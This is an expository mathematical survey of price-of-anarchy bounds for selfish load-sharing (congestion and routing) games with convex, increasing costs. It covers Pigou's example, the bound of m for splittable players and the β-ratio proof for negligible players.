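# Price of anarchy bounds for selfish load-sharing games with convex, increasing costs

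## The load-sharing game, its equilibria and the price of anarchy

In a load-sharing game, self-interested parties spread work, traffic or goods over a common set of resources, and the cost of using a resource rises for all its users as its total load grows. Examples include drivers choosing between roads and firms sending jobs to shared servers. Most of the literature calls these congestion games, or routing games when the resources are links in a network. Each party tries to minimize its own cost and ignores the cost it imposes on others, so the outcome often has a higher total cost than the best plan a single controller could impose. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio, over a class of games, of total cost at an equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. A value of 4/3 means that the total cost at equilibrium is never more than a third above the minimum.

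### Resources, loads and costs

A game has finitely many resources and a set of players. Player i has a fixed demand d_i and must place all of it, whatever the cost. Player i puts load x_e^i on resource e, and the total load there is x_e. Every player using the resource faces the same cost per unit, c_e(x_e), where the cost function c_e is nonnegative, continuous and nondecreasing. This cost can be a time, a price or a mixture. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, model freight companies and combine delay and price in one function by assigning a monetary value to time.

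The resources can be pictured as parallel servers or as road links. With servers, a player with d_i units of work may divide them among the servers in any nonnegative amounts that sum to d_i. With road links, a player has to move d_i units from an origin to a destination. A unit sent along a route adds to the load of every link on that route, and its cost is the sum of those links' costs. Parallel servers are the special case in which every route has one link. Both examples fit the general model in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026), where a player's feasible strategies can form any nonempty, compact, convex set of nonnegative load vectors.

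Player i's cost is the sum, over resources, of its own load times the unit cost:

C_i(x) = Σ_e x_e^i·c_e(x_e).

If a server with c(x) = x carries 2 units from one player and 3 from another, each unit costs 5, so the players pay 10 and 15. Adding the costs of all players and grouping the terms by resource gives the total cost

C(x) = Σ_e x_e·c_e(x_e),

to which the server in the example contributes 25. Total cost depends only on the loads x_e and not on whose load it is. A player's cost does depend on the division, and so does its incentive to change.

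### Negligible, splittable and indivisible players

The size of the players, and their freedom to divide what they carry, determine what counts as an equilibrium.

In a nonatomic game, the players form a continuum, like the drivers in a city's rush hour, and no single player affects any resource's cost. The index i then stands for a population with a common origin and destination, and x_e^i for the part of that population using e. An allocation is an equilibrium when each population uses only the options that cost it the least. Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium.

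In the atomic splittable game, there are finitely many players, each with a non-negligible load that it can divide among resources. For example, a shipping company may send part of its freight by a more expensive route to relieve a bottleneck that the rest of its freight has to pass through. The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can lower its cost C_i by changing how it divides its load while the other players keep their divisions fixed.

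Indivisible players also have non-negligible size, but each must put its whole demand on one option. Cominetti and colleagues mention shippers who insist on a single route to avoid misplacing goods. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) studies the version in which every player counts as one unit, so x_e is the number of players using e. At equilibrium, again, no player gains by switching alone, but here a player who switches must move its whole demand.

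An equilibrium exists when each player's load is negligible and, under the convexity condition below, when players can split their loads. If players have unequal loads that they cannot split, there may be no equilibrium in which each player chooses an option without randomizing.

### Three assumptions that share the name "convex cost"

Papers on these games often say that costs are convex. The phrase can refer to three different functions.

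Under the strictest reading of "convex costs", the unit cost c is itself convex, so each further unit of load raises the unit cost by at least as much as the one before. Cominetti and colleagues assume this for most of their results, and so does *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018).

A weaker condition is that x·c(x), the resource's contribution to total cost, is convex. Such a c is called semi-convex. For a twice differentiable c the test is

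2c'(x) + x·c''(x) ≥ 0.

Any convex, nondecreasing c satisfies the condition, since neither term is negative. The square root also satisfies it, although it is concave, because x·√x is convex. A cost that levels off can fail the condition. For example, when c(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the expression equals (2 − x)·e^(−x), which is negative for loads above 2.

The remaining condition is that each player's cost on a resource is convex in that player's own load. If the others put load s on a resource and player i adds r, player i's cost there is r·c(r + s). Its second derivative in r is 2c'(r + s) + r·c''(r + s). The test for semi-convexity at the total load is the same, except that r + s multiplies c'' instead of r. Harks shows that semi-convexity is enough when c is nondecreasing. If c''(r + s) is nonnegative, both terms are nonnegative. If c''(r + s) is negative, replacing the factor r with r + s does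 not increase the expression, and semi-convexity guarantees that the result is still nonnegative. Semi-convexity may not be enough if c is decreasing. For example, if c(x) = 1/x for positive loads, x·c(x) is constant and hence convex, but a player facing a positive load s has cost r/(r + s), which is concave in r.

The arguments in later sections draw on these conditions unevenly:

| Argument | What it needs from the cost functions |
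|---|---|
| Best-reply comparisons for general costs | c convex and increasing |
| First-order test for the planner's optimum | x·c(x) convex |
| Equilibrium inequality, negligible players | c continuous and nondecreasing; no convexity |
| Equilibrium inequality, splittable players | c differentiable; own cost convex for the "sufficient" half |
| Smoothness, indivisible players | c nonnegative and nondecreasing; no convexity |

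Some bounds for splittable players need assumptions beyond those listed in the table. Cominetti and colleagues use semi-convexity to narrow the range of loads they must search for a worst case, and they use full convexity of c to derive a bound based on how much the slope of c can vary.

### The equilibrium inequality

Most of the bounds start from an inequality that compares an equilibrium x with an arbitrary feasible allocation y. It comes from a standard fact about minimisation. Let f be a differentiable function on a convex set, and let x be a point of the set where f is smallest. Then for every other point y of the set,

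Σ_e (∂f/∂x_e)(x)·(y_e − x_e) ≥ 0.

If the sum were negative for some y, a short step from x towards y would lower f, and the step would stay in the set because the set is convex. The converse also holds when f is convex. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so f(y) is at least f(x) plus the sum. If the sum is nonnegative for every y, then x minimizes f over the set.

For a splittable player, f is the player's own cost C_i with the other players' loads held fixed. Its derivative with respect to x_e^i is the player's marginal cost,

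c_e(x_e) + x_e^i·c_e'(x_e).

The first term is what the extra unit itself pays. The second is the rise in cost that this unit inflicts on the load the player already has on the resource. With the sign turned round, the first-order condition becomes

Σ_e [c_e(x_e) + x_e^i·c_e'(x_e)]·(x_e^i − y_e^i) ≤ 0 for every feasible y^i.

Player i therefore has no feasible reallocation with a lower cost at the equilibrium's marginal costs. Summing these inequalities over all players gives an equivalent condition, since a y that changes only one player's load recovers that player's inequality. Harks states the summed inequality as a necessary and sufficient condition for a Nash equilibrium.

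The inequality is necessary for equilibrium if costs are differentiable and players can shift their load in small steps. It is also sufficient if each player's own cost is convex. Without convexity, a player could satisfy the inequality at a local minimum, or even a local maximum, while some distant division of its load had a much lower cost. Upper bounds on the price of anarchy use only necessity, because they start with an equilibrium and substitute the optimum for y. Convexity also supports the fixed-point argument that there is an equilibrium for these bounds to apply to.

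Negligible players have no load of their own to protect, and the second term of the marginal cost disappears. Their inequality is

Σ_e c_e(x_e)·(x_e − y_e) ≤ 0 for every feasible y.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, proves this by freezing every unit cost at its equilibrium value c_e(x_e). At frozen costs, the total is lowest when all the load is on the lowest-cost options. An equilibrium places the load this way, so its frozen cost, Σ_e c_e(x_e)·x_e, is no higher than that of any other allocation. Conversely, if an allocation minimises the frozen cost, no population uses an option that costs more than another open to it, so the allocation is an equilibrium by definition.

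Let Φ(x) be the sum, over all resources, of the area under the cost curve c_e from 0 to x_e. The derivative of Φ with respect to x_e is c_e(x_e), so the same inequality is the first-order condition for a minimum of Φ. Because each c_e is nondecreasing, Φ is convex and the condition is sufficient for a minimum. The argument uses no other property of the shape of c_e, so the negligible case needs no convexity assumption on costs.

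A planner minimising total cost would use the marginal cost c_e(x_e) + x_e·c_e'(x_e), where the second term is the extra cost to the load already on the resource. A negligible player ignores this term, while a splittable player counts only the part that falls on its own load. A single splittable player who owns the whole load therefore minimises total cost, as the planner would. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, use the fact that if every x·c_e(x) is convex, an optimal allocation is an equilibrium of the game in which negligible players face the planner's marginal costs instead of the actual costs.

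### The price of anarchy

For a single game, we consider the ratio of the highest total cost of any equilibrium to the minimum of C over all feasible allocations. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the supremum of this ratio over every game in the class. An upper bound therefore holds for every game in the class, whichever equilibrium the players reach. This generality makes the measure pessimistic, since a single contrived network can determine the value for the whole class.

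The definition of the price of anarchy includes a class of games as well as a ratio. The class can restrict the cost functions, the number or size of the players, or the shape of the network, and published bounds differ mainly in which of these they restrict. For instance, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, fix a set of allowed cost functions and leave the rest of the game unrestricted.

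Arthur Pigou described a choice between two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou intended the example to show that industries with decreasing returns need a tax on output. That argument was wrong, but the example became the starting point for the analysis of traffic congestion in the 1950s. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, introduced the equilibrium principle now named after Wardrop to traffic engineering. Robert Rosenthal defined congestion games with indivisible players in 1973. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the worst-case ratio for users who choose at random among parallel links and a planner who cares about the most heavily loaded link. Papadimitriou named it the "price of anarchy" two years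 later. Roughgarden and Tardos then applied the ratio to total cost in Wardrop's setting, in work published in a journal in 2002. They proved that with costs of the form ax + b, the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network.

### Pigou's example

Two links join an origin to a destination, and one unit of load has to cross. The first link costs 1 per unit at any load, like a wide but slow road. The second costs x per unit when its load is x.

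Suppose first that each player's load is negligible. If any players use the first link, the load on the second is below 1, so its cost is also below 1 and those on the first link would do better to switch. At equilibrium, everyone therefore uses the second link and incurs a cost of 1, and the total cost is 1.

If a planner puts a fraction x of the players on the second link and 1 − x on the first, the total cost is x² + (1 − x). The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The equilibrium total is 1, so the ratio is 4/3. Under the planner's division, half of the players have their cost reduced to 1/2, and the other half still have cost 1. This division is not an equilibrium, because each player on the first link would gain by switching to the second.

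Checking the equilibrium inequality leads to the same conclusion. At the equilibrium both links cost 1, so every feasible y has frozen cost 1, the same as the equilibrium, and the inequality holds with equality. At the planner's division the links cost 1 and 1/2. With these costs frozen, sending all the load over the second link would cost 1/2, less than the 3/4 for the planner's division, so the inequality fails.

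The equilibrium on the same two links changes if n splittable players each own 1/n of the load. Each player's marginal cost on the second link is x + x^i, where x is the total load there and x^i is the player's own load, and at equilibrium this equals 1. Every player then sends 1/(n + 1) over the second link, so the load there is n/(n + 1) and the total cost is 1 − n/(n + 1)². The total cost is 3/4 with one player, which is the optimum, 7/9 with two and about 0.917 with ten, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Larger players therefore lead to a lower total cost on these links, but Cominetti and colleagues found networks in which splittable players do worse than negligible ones.

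Now suppose two players each carry an indivisible load of 1/2. If both use the second link, each has a cost of 1 per unit and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with total cost 1. If they use different links, the player on the first link has a cost of 1 per unit and would have the same cost after switching, so this is also an equilibrium, with total cost 3/4. The ratio for this game is 4/3 at the first equilibrium and 1 at the second, so the definition specifies the worst equilibrium.

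Replace the cost x of the second link by x^p, for a whole number p of at least 1, and return to negligible players. The equilibrium does not change: all the load takes the second link, because its cost stays below 1 until the load reaches 1, and the total is 1. The planner now minimises x^(p+1) + (1 − x). Setting the derivative (p + 1)·x^p − 1 to zero gives x = (p + 1)^(−1/p), and substituting this back gives the minimum total

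1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p).

| Degree p | Planner's load on the second link | Minimum total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

For large p, moving a small share of the load to the first link greatly lowers the cost of the second. With p = 100, moving about 4.5 percent of the load lowers this cost from 1 to 1/101, and nearly all the players benefit. The minimum total cost behaves like (ln p)/p, so the ratio grows without bound, like p/ln p.

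Every x^p here is convex and increasing, so those two properties alone cannot give a finite bound for negligible players. At the equilibrium, a player on the second link has a cost of 1 but adds p to the combined cost of the others, and convexity does not limit p. A finite bound for negligible players must therefore depend on how steeply the cost functions in the class can rise, as measured, for example, by the ratio parameter β.

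## What best-reply comparisons prove for any convex, increasing cost

On Pigou's two links, the ratio for negligible players grows without limit as the degree of the cost function rises. But when m players can split their loads across parallel links, the total cost at equilibrium is at most m times the minimum, however steeply the costs rise. The proof compares each player's equilibrium division of load with one alternative, and uses only the fact that the player would not gain by switching to it. The comparison also works on some networks beyond parallel links. It fails when players have different origins and destinations, where two players are enough to make the ratio unbounded.

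### Existence and uniqueness of equilibrium

Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists in any game where each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in the player's own strategy, over a compact convex set. Orda, Rom and Shimkin noted in 1993 that this covers splittable routing, where the payoff is the negative of the cost. If costs are nondecreasing and semi-convex and the other players' loads are fixed, player i minimises a continuous convex function over a compact convex set, so its best replies form a nonempty convex set. These sets vary with the others' loads regularly enough for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply, so there is an allocation in which every player's division is a best reply to the rest.

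Uniqueness is harder to secure. Negligible players have the same unit costs at every equilibrium, because all their equilibria minimise the convex function Φ. Splittable players have a similar function when costs are affine, c_e(x) = q_e·x + r_e. Cominetti and colleagues show that the equilibria then minimise

Σ_e [½·q_e·(x_e² + Σ_i (x_e^i)²) + r_e·x_e],

whose derivative with respect to x_e^i is player i's marginal cost. The function is convex, and strictly convex if every slope q_e is positive, in which case there is only one equilibrium. For general convex costs no such function is available.

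Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues (2009), in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, constructed the first games with several equilibria in which all players face the same cost functions. In one, two players share an origin and destination on a network of four nodes, with a link between every pair. Their demands are about 1,425 and 285. From one equilibrium to the other, the larger player moves 8 units off the direct link, and the smaller player moves 5 units onto it from a three-link route. The total loads hardly change, but on three links they cross a corner in the cost function. On the direct link, for example, the load falls from 610.8 to 607.8 and the slope of the cost drops from 1 to 0.57. The slope determines how much a player's own load adds to its marginal cost, so both ways of dividing the load between the players can satisfy the equilibrium conditions. The larger player's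 marginal cost is 1,360 at one equilibrium and 1,170 at the other. The total costs, computed from the published loads, differ by less than 0.1 percent.

On parallel links, the equilibrium is unique if costs are convex and strictly increasing. Suppose there were two equilibria, and that from the first to the second, some player's load and the total load both rose on link a and both fell on link b. The player's marginal cost would then rise on a and fall on b. But the player used b at the first equilibrium, so its marginal cost there was no higher on b than on a. After the changes, it must be strictly higher on a than on b, which contradicts the player's use of a at the second equilibrium. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that two different equilibria on parallel links would always involve such a player, allowing for links where the total load stays the same. They also identify every network shape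 that guarantees uniqueness. For two players, these are the shapes that do not contain the four-node network of their example, even with some of its links subdivided.

Two papers from 2026 give further conditions. In *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics*, Harks asks which cost functions guarantee a single equilibrium whatever the players' feasible sets. The answer applies to any set of twice continuously differentiable, nondecreasing, semi-convex costs that contains, along with each c, all functions αc + β with α > 0. Every game with m ≥ 2 players and costs from the set has exactly one equilibrium if and only if each c satisfies

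x·c''(x) ≤ (2 + 4/(m − 1))·c'(x) for all x ≥ 0

and c(x) + x·c'(x) is strictly increasing. Restricting the games to directed networks does not weaken the requirement.

The curvature condition limits a feedback between large and small players. Suppose one player carries the whole load s on a resource and withdraws a small unit, while the other m − 1 players together add two units, so the total load rises by one. The large player's marginal cost rises by s·c''(s) even though it has withdrawn load, which gives it a reason to withdraw more. The other players' marginal costs rise by c'(s)·(1 + 2/(m − 1)) each, which discourages them from adding load. If we weight each change by the size of the move, the second effect is at least as strong as the first exactly when the inequality holds at s.

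For the cost x^d, the condition is d ≤ 3 + 4/(m − 1). This allows degrees up to seven with two players and up to five with three, but only up to three if the number of players is unlimited. The US Bureau of Public Roads' standard road-delay function has degree four, so costs of that form, with any positive coefficient and any constant, guarantee a unique equilibrium for up to five players, but some six-player game with such costs has more than one.

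If the costs satisfy the same curvature inequality, Frank-Wolfe dynamics converge to the set of equilibria from any starting point. In these dynamics, each player continuously shifts its load towards the division that would be cheapest at the current marginal costs. Harks's exact result is for a variant that adds a quadratic penalty, of any positive weight η, to the choice of target. Its rest points need not be equilibria of the original game. For a set of costs closed under the same scaling and shifting, these rest points are stable in every game and for every η if and only if the inequality holds. A three-player game with polynomial costs of degree six has an unstable rest point, and no three-player game has one if its costs are polynomials of lower degree with nonnegative coefficients. On parallel links, every rest point at which all players use all links is locally stable, even if the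 costs violate the inequality.

Harks (2026), *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, instead restricts the feasible sets. Each player has a fixed demand and faces upper limits on the load it may put on each group of resources. These limits must be submodular, meaning that adding a resource to a group raises the limit by no more than adding it to any subset of that group would. Parallel links are the case in which no limit is below the player's demand. The equilibrium is unique if costs are continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex, even if players have different cost functions.

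If those costs are also affine, with rational coefficients and positive slopes, and the limits are whole numbers, an algorithm finds the exact equilibrium in polynomial time. It first makes the players move load in large packets, then repeatedly halves the packet size and repairs the previous equilibrium. But on general networks, Klimm and Warode proved that finding an equilibrium with player-specific affine costs is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. If the affine costs are the same for all players, minimising the convex function above gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

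### The bound of m on parallel links

The bounds on total cost do not require a unique equilibrium. Harks (2010) proved in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* that with m players on parallel links, the price of anarchy is at most m. The players may have different demands, and the costs need only be nondecreasing, differentiable and semi-convex.

Let x be an equilibrium and y an allocation with the lowest total cost. Write D for the total demand, and s_e = x_e − x_e^i for the load that players other than i put on link e. Define the room for player i on link e as the part of the optimal load that the others leave free:

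r_e = max{0, y_e − s_e}.

The total room is at least player i's demand, d_i. The optimal loads y_e sum to D and the other players' loads s_e sum to D − d_i, so the differences y_e − s_e sum to d_i. Replacing negative differences with zero cannot decrease the sum.

Let R be the total room, and let player i put a load of g_e = r_e·d_i/R on each link e, which fills only part of the room if R exceeds d_i. For example, suppose the optimal loads on two links are 3 and 2, the other players' loads are 1 and 3, and player i has 1 unit. The room is 2 on the first link and 0 on the second, so player i puts the whole unit on the first link and fills half the room there. The loads g_e are nonnegative and sum to d_i, and every player may use every link, so g is a feasible division for player i.

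On each link where g_e is positive, the new total s_e + g_e is at most y_e, so the unit cost is at most c_e(y_e). Player i's own load g_e is also at most y_e. At equilibrium player i cannot gain by switching to g, and therefore

C_i(x) ≤ Σ_e g_e·c_e(s_e + g_e) ≤ Σ_e g_e·c_e(y_e) ≤ Σ_e y_e·c_e(y_e) = C(y).

Every player's equilibrium cost is thus at most the whole of the optimal total cost. Adding the m inequalities gives C(x) ≤ m·C(y).

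This calculation needs only nonnegative, nondecreasing costs and players who can divide their loads freely. The semi-convexity assumption ensures that an equilibrium exists. The last inequality, which replaces player i's load with the entire optimal load on each link, seems to be the loosest step. Doing this for each player produces the factor m. A two-player example shows that the inequality can still be nearly tight.

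### A two-player game with ratio 1.8

Two players each have 1 unit of load. Link A costs 10 per unit at any load. Link B costs max{0, 9x − 17} per unit at load x, so it is free up to a load of 17/9, after which its cost rises steeply.

If both players use only link B, its load is 2 and its unit cost is 1, so each player pays 1. A player that moves t units to link A, for t up to 1/9, pays

10t + (1 − t)(1 − 9t) = 1 + 9t².

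Moving more than 1/9 costs at least 10/9, because link B is free by then and each unit on A costs 10. Neither player gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is 2.

A planner would move 1/9 of a unit to link A, which makes link B free and brings the total cost to 10/9. Moving less leaves a charge on nearly two units, and moving more adds cost on link A without reducing the cost on B. The ratio is 2/(10/9) = 1.8.

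To apply the proof to one of the players, we start from the optimal loads, which are 1/9 on A and 17/9 on B. The other player has 1 unit on B, so the room is 1/9 on A and 8/9 on B, which adds up to exactly the player's demand. Filling it would cost the player 10/9. This is the entire optimal total, because the other player's cost would be zero. The player's equilibrium cost of 1 is only slightly lower. Either player could relieve the congestion alone, but half of the saving on link B would go to the other player.

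The example extends to m players with 1 unit each. For a large number N, let link A cost N + 1 and link B cost max{0, Nx − (mN − 1)}. When everyone uses B, its unit cost is 1, and a player that moves t units, for t up to 1/N, pays 1 + N·t². The equilibrium total is m. Moving 1/N of a unit to link A reduces the total to (N + 1)/N, so the ratio is at least

m·N/(N + 1),

which approaches m as N grows. No smaller constant than m can therefore hold for all convex costs on parallel links. Rounding the corner and adding a very small slope makes the cost on B differentiable and strictly increasing, with an arbitrarily small effect on the ratio.

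### Series-parallel networks and equal players

The proof for parallel links requires a feasible way to fit a player's load inside the room. On a network, a player needs room on every link of a route from its origin to its destination, so room on individual links is not enough.

Series-parallel networks provide such routes when all players have the same origin and destination. One builds these networks from single links by repeatedly joining two smaller networks end to end or side by side. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010) state in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* that the price of anarchy on these networks is at most the number of players. Harks's argument extends to them because of a lemma from the 2009 paper on multiple equilibria. By that lemma, if one flow has a larger volume than another, some route carries more of the larger flow than of the smaller on every link.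 The optimal flow has volume D and the players other than i send only D − d_i, so some route has room on every link. Player i sends load along it until a link fills up, then finds another route in the same way, continuing until it has placed its whole demand. Each round either fills a link or places the last of the load, so the procedure ends. The cost comparison is then the same as on parallel links.

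This construction can fail when a link connects two routes. Suppose the optimal flow sends one unit from s through a to t and another from s through b to t, while the other players send one unit from s to a to b to t. The links from a to t and from s to b are below their optimal load, but the links from s to a and from b to t have already reached theirs. The remaining unit therefore cannot reach t without exceeding the optimal load on some link.

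If the players all have the same demand, the bound holds on any network with a common origin and destination. Cominetti and colleagues show that the equilibrium loads minimise

P(x) = C(x) + (m − 1)·Φ(x),

where Φ is the sum of the areas under the cost curves. The derivative of P with respect to x_e is m·c_e(x_e) + x_e·c_e'(x_e), which is m times the marginal cost of a player who carries 1/m of the load on e. A nondecreasing cost curve never rises above c_e(y_e) before load y_e, so Φ(y) ≤ C(y). It follows that

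C(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ P(y) ≤ m·C(y).

Harks credits this bound to Cominetti and colleagues. Their function also shows how the number of players affects total cost when total demand is fixed. As m increases, Φ receives more weight relative to C, so the minimiser moves towards a lower Φ and a higher total cost. Total cost at equilibrium therefore never falls when more, smaller players share the same demand, and it never exceeds the total cost for negligible players. The results extend to unequal players if every link in use carries load from all of them.

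### Merging negligible players on parallel links

Players of unequal size do not always use the same links, so the formula for equal players does not cover the case where some negligible players form a large group and others do not. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006) found in *The Effect of Collusion in Congestion Games* that, on parallel links, the total cost at equilibrium does not rise when negligible players form groups that each minimise their members' combined cost. Every upper bound for negligible players on parallel links therefore also holds for splittable players. In other games, such groups can raise the total cost by an arbitrarily large factor, even when costs are convex.

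Bhaskar and colleagues extended the favourable result to series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination, for differentiable, nondecreasing, convex costs. For affine costs, they start from players with equal demand and gradually transfer demand from smaller players to larger ones. The total cost starts no higher than the total for negligible players and never rises during the transfer.

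For other convex costs, they replace each cost function with its tangent at the splittable equilibrium. The tangent has the same value and slope there, so the equilibrium and its total cost do not change. Everywhere else the tangent lies on or below the original curve, and on a series-parallel network, lowering the cost functions cannot raise the total cost for negligible players. The ratio of the splittable total to the negligible total is therefore no larger with the original costs than with the tangents. Because the tangents are affine, the affine case shows that this ratio is at most 1.

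The price of anarchy in these networks is therefore at most the number of players, and also at most the bound for negligible players with the same class of costs. For polynomials of degree d, the second bound grows like d/ln d. The number of players is the better bound when a few large players face very steep costs.

### Two players with an unbounded ratio

Harks shows that when players have different origins and destinations, no bound depending only on the number of players can hold, even for two players. In the counterexample, one player must send M units of load over a shared link with cost max{0, x − M}. The other can divide 1 unit between the shared link and a private link that costs 1 per unit.

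The shared link is free for the large player alone, but every unit that the small player adds raises its cost for both. If the small player puts z units there, the unit cost is z and the small player pays

z² + (1 − z).

This is lowest at z = 1/2, so at equilibrium the small player's cost is 3/4 instead of the 1 it would incur on its private link. The large player's cost is M/2 instead of 0. The total cost is M/2 + 3/4.

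For M ≥ 1, the minimum total is 1, reached when the small player uses only its private link. The ratio is therefore M/2 + 3/4, which is 5.75 for M = 10 and 50.75 for M = 100. Harks notes that a smooth curve can replace the corner at M if it has the same cost and slope at the equilibrium load.

The comparison from the parallel-link proof still works for the small player. The optimal loads are M on the shared link and 1 on the private link, and the large player leaves exactly 1 unit of room on the private link. The small player's cost is 3/4, which is below the optimal total of 1.

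The room for the large player still adds up to its demand of M, with M − 1/2 on the shared link, where the small player has put half a unit, and 1/2 on the private link. But the large player cannot use the private link, so it cannot fill this room. It has to put all M units on the shared link, where the load then exceeds the optimal load by half a unit and all M units incur the higher cost. The inequality C_i(x) ≤ C(y) then fails for any M above 2.

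## Negligible players: bounds from the equilibrium inequality and the ratio β

There are infinitely many negligible players, so a bound equal to the number of players is useless. A finite bound has to come from the class of cost functions.

The function Φ, which adds up the areas under the cost curves, already gives such a bound. Suppose every cost is a polynomial of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. The area under the curve up to load x is then at least x·c(x)/(d + 1), and it is never more than x·c(x). An equilibrium x minimises Φ, so for every feasible y,

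C(x) ≤ (d + 1)·Φ(x) ≤ (d + 1)·Φ(y) ≤ (d + 1)·C(y).

Hoefer's lecture slides, *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, give the bound of d + 1, which is correct but loose. For affine costs it gives 2, while the true value is 4/3, and for degree four it gives 5, while the true value is about 2.15. The bound is loose because its proof replaces total cost with Φ and then converts back. A proof that starts from the equilibrium inequality and uses total cost throughout gives the exact values.

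### The proof

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, found a proof of only a few lines. Let x be an equilibrium and y any feasible allocation. At the unit costs of the equilibrium, y is no cheaper than x:

C(x) = Σ_e x_e·c_e(x_e) ≤ Σ_e y_e·c_e(x_e).

The right-hand side is not the total cost of y, because it charges the loads of y at the equilibrium's unit costs. Adding and subtracting C(y) separates the true cost from the error:

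Σ_e y_e·c_e(x_e) = C(y) + Σ_e y_e·[c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)].

Now suppose there is a number β below 1 such that, on every resource,

y_e·[c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)] ≤ β·x_e·c_e(x_e).

Summing over resources shows that the error is at most β·C(x). Therefore C(x) ≤ C(y) + β·C(x), and

C(x) ≤ C(y)/(1 − β).

Taking y to be an optimal allocation gives the bound on the price of anarchy.

The proof uses the players' incentives and the shape of the network only in the first inequality. The remaining steps treat each resource separately, so β depends on the cost functions and not on the network's shape.

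For affine costs c_e(x) = q_e·x + r_e, the inequality on each resource holds with β = 1/4. The square (y_e − x_e/2)² is never negative, so y_e·(x_e − y_e) ≤ x_e²/4. Multiplying by q_e gives

y_e·[c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)] ≤ q_e·x_e²/4 ≤ ¼·x_e·c_e(x_e),

and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Every step is an equality for Pigou's two links with costs 1 and x. The planner puts half the load on the rising link, where the error term is ½·(1 − ½) = 1/4, a quarter of the equilibrium total.

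Since y can be any feasible allocation, the theorem also limits the harm from adding a link to a network. In Braess's paradox, a new link raises everyone's cost at equilibrium. In the standard example, one unit of load travels from s to t through either u or w. The links from s to u and from w to t cost x, and the links from u to t and from s to w cost 1. Half the load goes each way, for a total cost of 1.5. Adding a free link from u to w shifts all the load to the path s, u, w, t and raises the total to 2. The old allocation is still feasible in the larger network, so the new equilibrium can cost at most 1/(1 − β) times the old equilibrium. With affine costs that factor is 4/3, which equals the increase in the example.

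The same bound applies to the worst individual cost when all players have the same origin and destination. At equilibrium they all have the same cost, so it equals the average, C(x)/D, where D is total demand. In any other allocation y, the highest cost on a route in use is at least the average, C(y)/D. Correa and colleagues conclude, in the paper that introduced the geometric version of the proof, that a planner who cares only about the worst-off player can improve on the equilibrium by at most the factor 1/(1 − β).

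### β as a ratio of two rectangles

For a class of cost functions, β is the supremum of

x·(c(v) − c(x)) / (v·c(v))

over every c in the class, every load v and every x ≥ 0, with 0/0 counted as 0. Here v is the load on a resource at equilibrium and x is the load in the alternative allocation. Only values of x below v matter, because a nondecreasing cost makes the numerator zero or negative beyond v. Within that range the ratio is at most 1, so β is never above 1.

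The ratio can be pictured on a graph of the cost curve from load 0 to load v. The rectangle with opposite corners at the origin and (v, c(v)) has area v·c(v), the resource's contribution to total cost at equilibrium. A smaller rectangle has opposite corners at a point (x, c(x)) on the curve and at the top left corner of the large one. Its width is x and its height is c(v) − c(x), so its area is the numerator of the ratio. β is the largest share of the large rectangle that such a small rectangle can fill.

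If the curve is a straight line, the small rectangle lies inside the triangle between the line, the vertical axis and the top edge. With its corner on the line, the rectangle can fill at most half of that triangle, and the triangle fills at most half of the large rectangle, so β is again 1/4. A curve that stays low and then rises steeply leaves more space above it, so β is larger.

To compute β for c(x) = x^d, write t = x/v for the alternative load as a share of the equilibrium load. The ratio becomes t·(1 − t^d), whose derivative 1 − (d + 1)·t^d is zero at t = (d + 1)^(−1/d). Substituting this value gives

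β = d/(d + 1)^(1 + 1/d).

Lower-degree terms do not raise the value. If c is a polynomial of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, then c(t·v) ≥ t^d·c(v) for every t between 0 and 1, because the inequality holds for each term. The ratio is therefore at most t·(1 − t^d), as before.

| Unit costs in the class | β | Bound 1/(1 − β) | Demand factor 1 + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.250 | 1.333 | 1.250 |
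| Polynomials of degree at most 2 | 0.385 | 1.626 | 1.385 |
| Polynomials of degree at most 3 | 0.472 | 1.896 | 1.472 |
| Polynomials of degree at most 4 | 0.535 | 2.151 | 1.535 |
| All continuous, nondecreasing functions | 1 | none | 2 |

The last column refers to a result about extra demand, proved below. The polynomial bounds grow like d/ln d. Pigou's example with cost x^d reaches each of them, so none can be lowered without further assumptions, such as that congestion adds little to the cost of an empty resource.

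The same method covers costs that are not polynomials. Every nonnegative concave function satisfies c(t·v) ≥ t·c(v), which is the inequality for degree one, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for all concave costs. For the particular concave cost c(x) = ln(1 + x), Correa and colleagues also found a bound on the difference. Here c(v) − c(t·v) is at most −ln t, so the error on a resource is at most −v·t·ln t, which never exceeds v/e, where e ≈ 2.718. No link carries more than the total demand D, so in a network with n links,

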